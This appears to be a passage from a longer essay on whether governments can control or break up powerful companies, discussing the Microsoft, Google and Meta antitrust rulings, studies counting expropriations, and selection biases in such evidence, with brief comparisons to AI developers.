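Governments also fail to break up firms because their own courts refuse. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. On 28 June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed unanimously that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but overturned the breakup order. Jackson had not held a hearing on the evidence about remedies, and he had secretly given interviews to reporters during the case. The Justice Department could have asked another judge for a breakup, but in September 2001, under a new president, it announced that it would not.

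Google has avoided a breakup twice. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally maintained its position in online search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution deals, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, and let it keep paying to be the default search engine on new devices.

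The other case concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found an illegal monopoly there in April 2025, but on 2 September 2026 she refused to make Google sell AdX, its exchange for advertising space. Google must stop tying AdX to its other products and give rivals access to AdX's bids. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that a monitor will oversee compliance and that the changes must stay in place for six years, rather than the 15 the government wanted.

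National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, which approves of the ruling, sets out Brinkema's reasons. A breakup requires a strong causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, and she thought that lawful advantages had contributed a great deal to the monopoly. The government had not found a suitable buyer. AdX also relies on Google infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code. Moving systems of that size has taken five to eight years elsewhere, while Google could carry out the changes to its conduct within 15 months. Such a long move would need a lot of work from engineers who understand the system, so the firm's reliance on its staff, which is supposed to make it controllable, also made it harder to divide.

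The government argued that it could not trust Google to run its ad exchange fairly. According to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*, Judge Brinkema answered that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a forced sale. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and Google could face contempt penalties and private lawsuits if it did not. Brinkema kept the company intact partly because she expected milder measures to control it, so her ruling is poor evidence that the state could not have broken it up.

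Whether Google counts as a controlled firm depends on the outcome being explained. It does if control includes any power to change what a firm does, but not if only breakups and takeovers count. Collier and Mahoney found that experts who argue about selection bias often disagree about the outcome under study. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had won "substantial relief", while Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Another authority could still reach a different result. The European Commission holds that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

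The case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social media. The FTC objects that he should have judged the market as it was in 2020, when the agency sued, rather than at trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. If Meta is right about the law, the government can lose its power to break up a firm just because the market changes before trial.

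Even the milder orders take time to carry out. Nearly a year after his final order in the search case, Mehta was worried about how long the preparations to carry it out were taking, according to Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. All three cases were unfinished in early December 2026. The D.C. Circuit will hear the search and Meta appeals in January, Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. In mid-November the two sides in the advertising case were still working through the final judgment, which Google plans to appeal, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. American agencies have no wins and three losses in their attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

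The government lost these cases because judges applied rules that limit what it may do to a business. Employees did not cause any of the defeats, and none of the companies defied a court. Legal recognition therefore protects firms from the state as well as exposing them to it, and an AI developer with good lawyers can use the same rules. The cases don't show what would happen if Congress passed a law requiring a breakup.

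### Counting expropriations and breakups

Researchers have tried to count all takeovers, not just the famous ones. Stephen Kobrin's *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) covered 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1979. Kobrin counted all the foreign firms taken in the same industry, country and year as a single act, and found more than 500 acts. They peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell below 20 a year by the end of the decade. His earlier count, which ended in 1976, included about 1,500 firms, which he estimated to be roughly 5 percent of the foreign-owned firms in those countries.

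Kobrin thought government takeovers of foreign firms declined because governments had trained enough administrators to tax and regulate the firms effectively, so they had less reason to own them. If he was right, the number of takeovers can fall while government control increases.

Christopher Hajzler (2012), in *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, extended the count to 1993–2006. He found far fewer acts of expropriation than in the 1970s. Governments took mining and oil companies much more often than those industries' share of foreign investment would predict. An owner cannot move a mine or an oil field abroad, which fits the view that control is easiest over physical things within the state's reach. But minerals are also unusually profitable to seize, so the pattern may reflect governments' motives more than their abilities.

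In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin tried to explain the timing of takeovers. Their data cover oil nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and include the years in which governments took nothing, which avoids the mistake Geddes describes. They found that governments nationalized more often when oil prices were high and when political institutions put few limits on the executive.

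In an invented example, an oil field earns 100 units a year when prices are high and 40 when they are low, and the government collects half in tax. If the government seized the field, the field would earn only 70 percent as much, and the government would lose another 15 units because other investors would stay away. When prices are high, seizure brings in 70 − 15 = 55 units, compared with 50 in tax. When prices are low, it brings in 28 − 15 = 13, compared with 20. The government is equally able to seize the field in both cases but gains from doing so only when prices are high.

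Oil companies have employees and charters whether prices are high or low, so the years with takeovers differ from other years mostly in how much governments wanted to take companies over. This fits the idea that the state could have controlled many of the firms it left alone. Because the companies always depended on employees and legal recognition, the study cannot show whether that dependence was necessary for control.

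These counts also record only completed takeovers, so a year in which a government tried to seize a company and failed looks the same as a year in which it never tried. Kobrin and Hajzler cover only foreign firms in developing countries, whose governments were often weaker than the home governments of the firms they seized.

Crandall's study of American antitrust cases is similarly limited because it leaves out the cases the government lost. Structural remedies make up 28 percent of his 336 cases. If the government had also lost 100 cases, they would make up about 22 percent of the total. The study also omits firms the government never sued, and there is no agreed list of firms powerful enough to deserve a lawsuit.

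### Control that leaves no record

Some biases make states look weaker than they are. Many firms obey before any case arises, and datasets seldom record their obedience. Suppose 100 pairs of companies consider mergers that the law forbids. Ninety pairs give up because their lawyers expect to lose, and ten go ahead because their cases look stronger. If the courts block four of the ten, the government wins only 40 percent of its cases, although it has prevented 94 of the 100 mergers. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued more generally in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that people tend to settle clear disputes, so the cases that reach a verdict are unusually close ones. But deterrence is a risky explanation, because a deterred firm looks just like one that never wanted to break the law.

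Firms that committed abuses are also better known than firms that obeyed the law. Historians have written many books about the East India Company and United Fruit, and very few about companies that paid their taxes and cooperated with inspectors. Someone who knows firms mainly from books about abuses will probably think they are harder to control than they are. The well-known failures of control are no more representative than the well-known successes, since people remember both for how they ended.

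Grace observes that corporations have never caused an existential disaster. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone able to look back will find that no disaster has killed everyone, whether the risk was tiny or large. For ordinary firms, this probably weakens the evidence only slightly, because near misses would have left survivors to describe them, and no known firm has come close to killing everyone.
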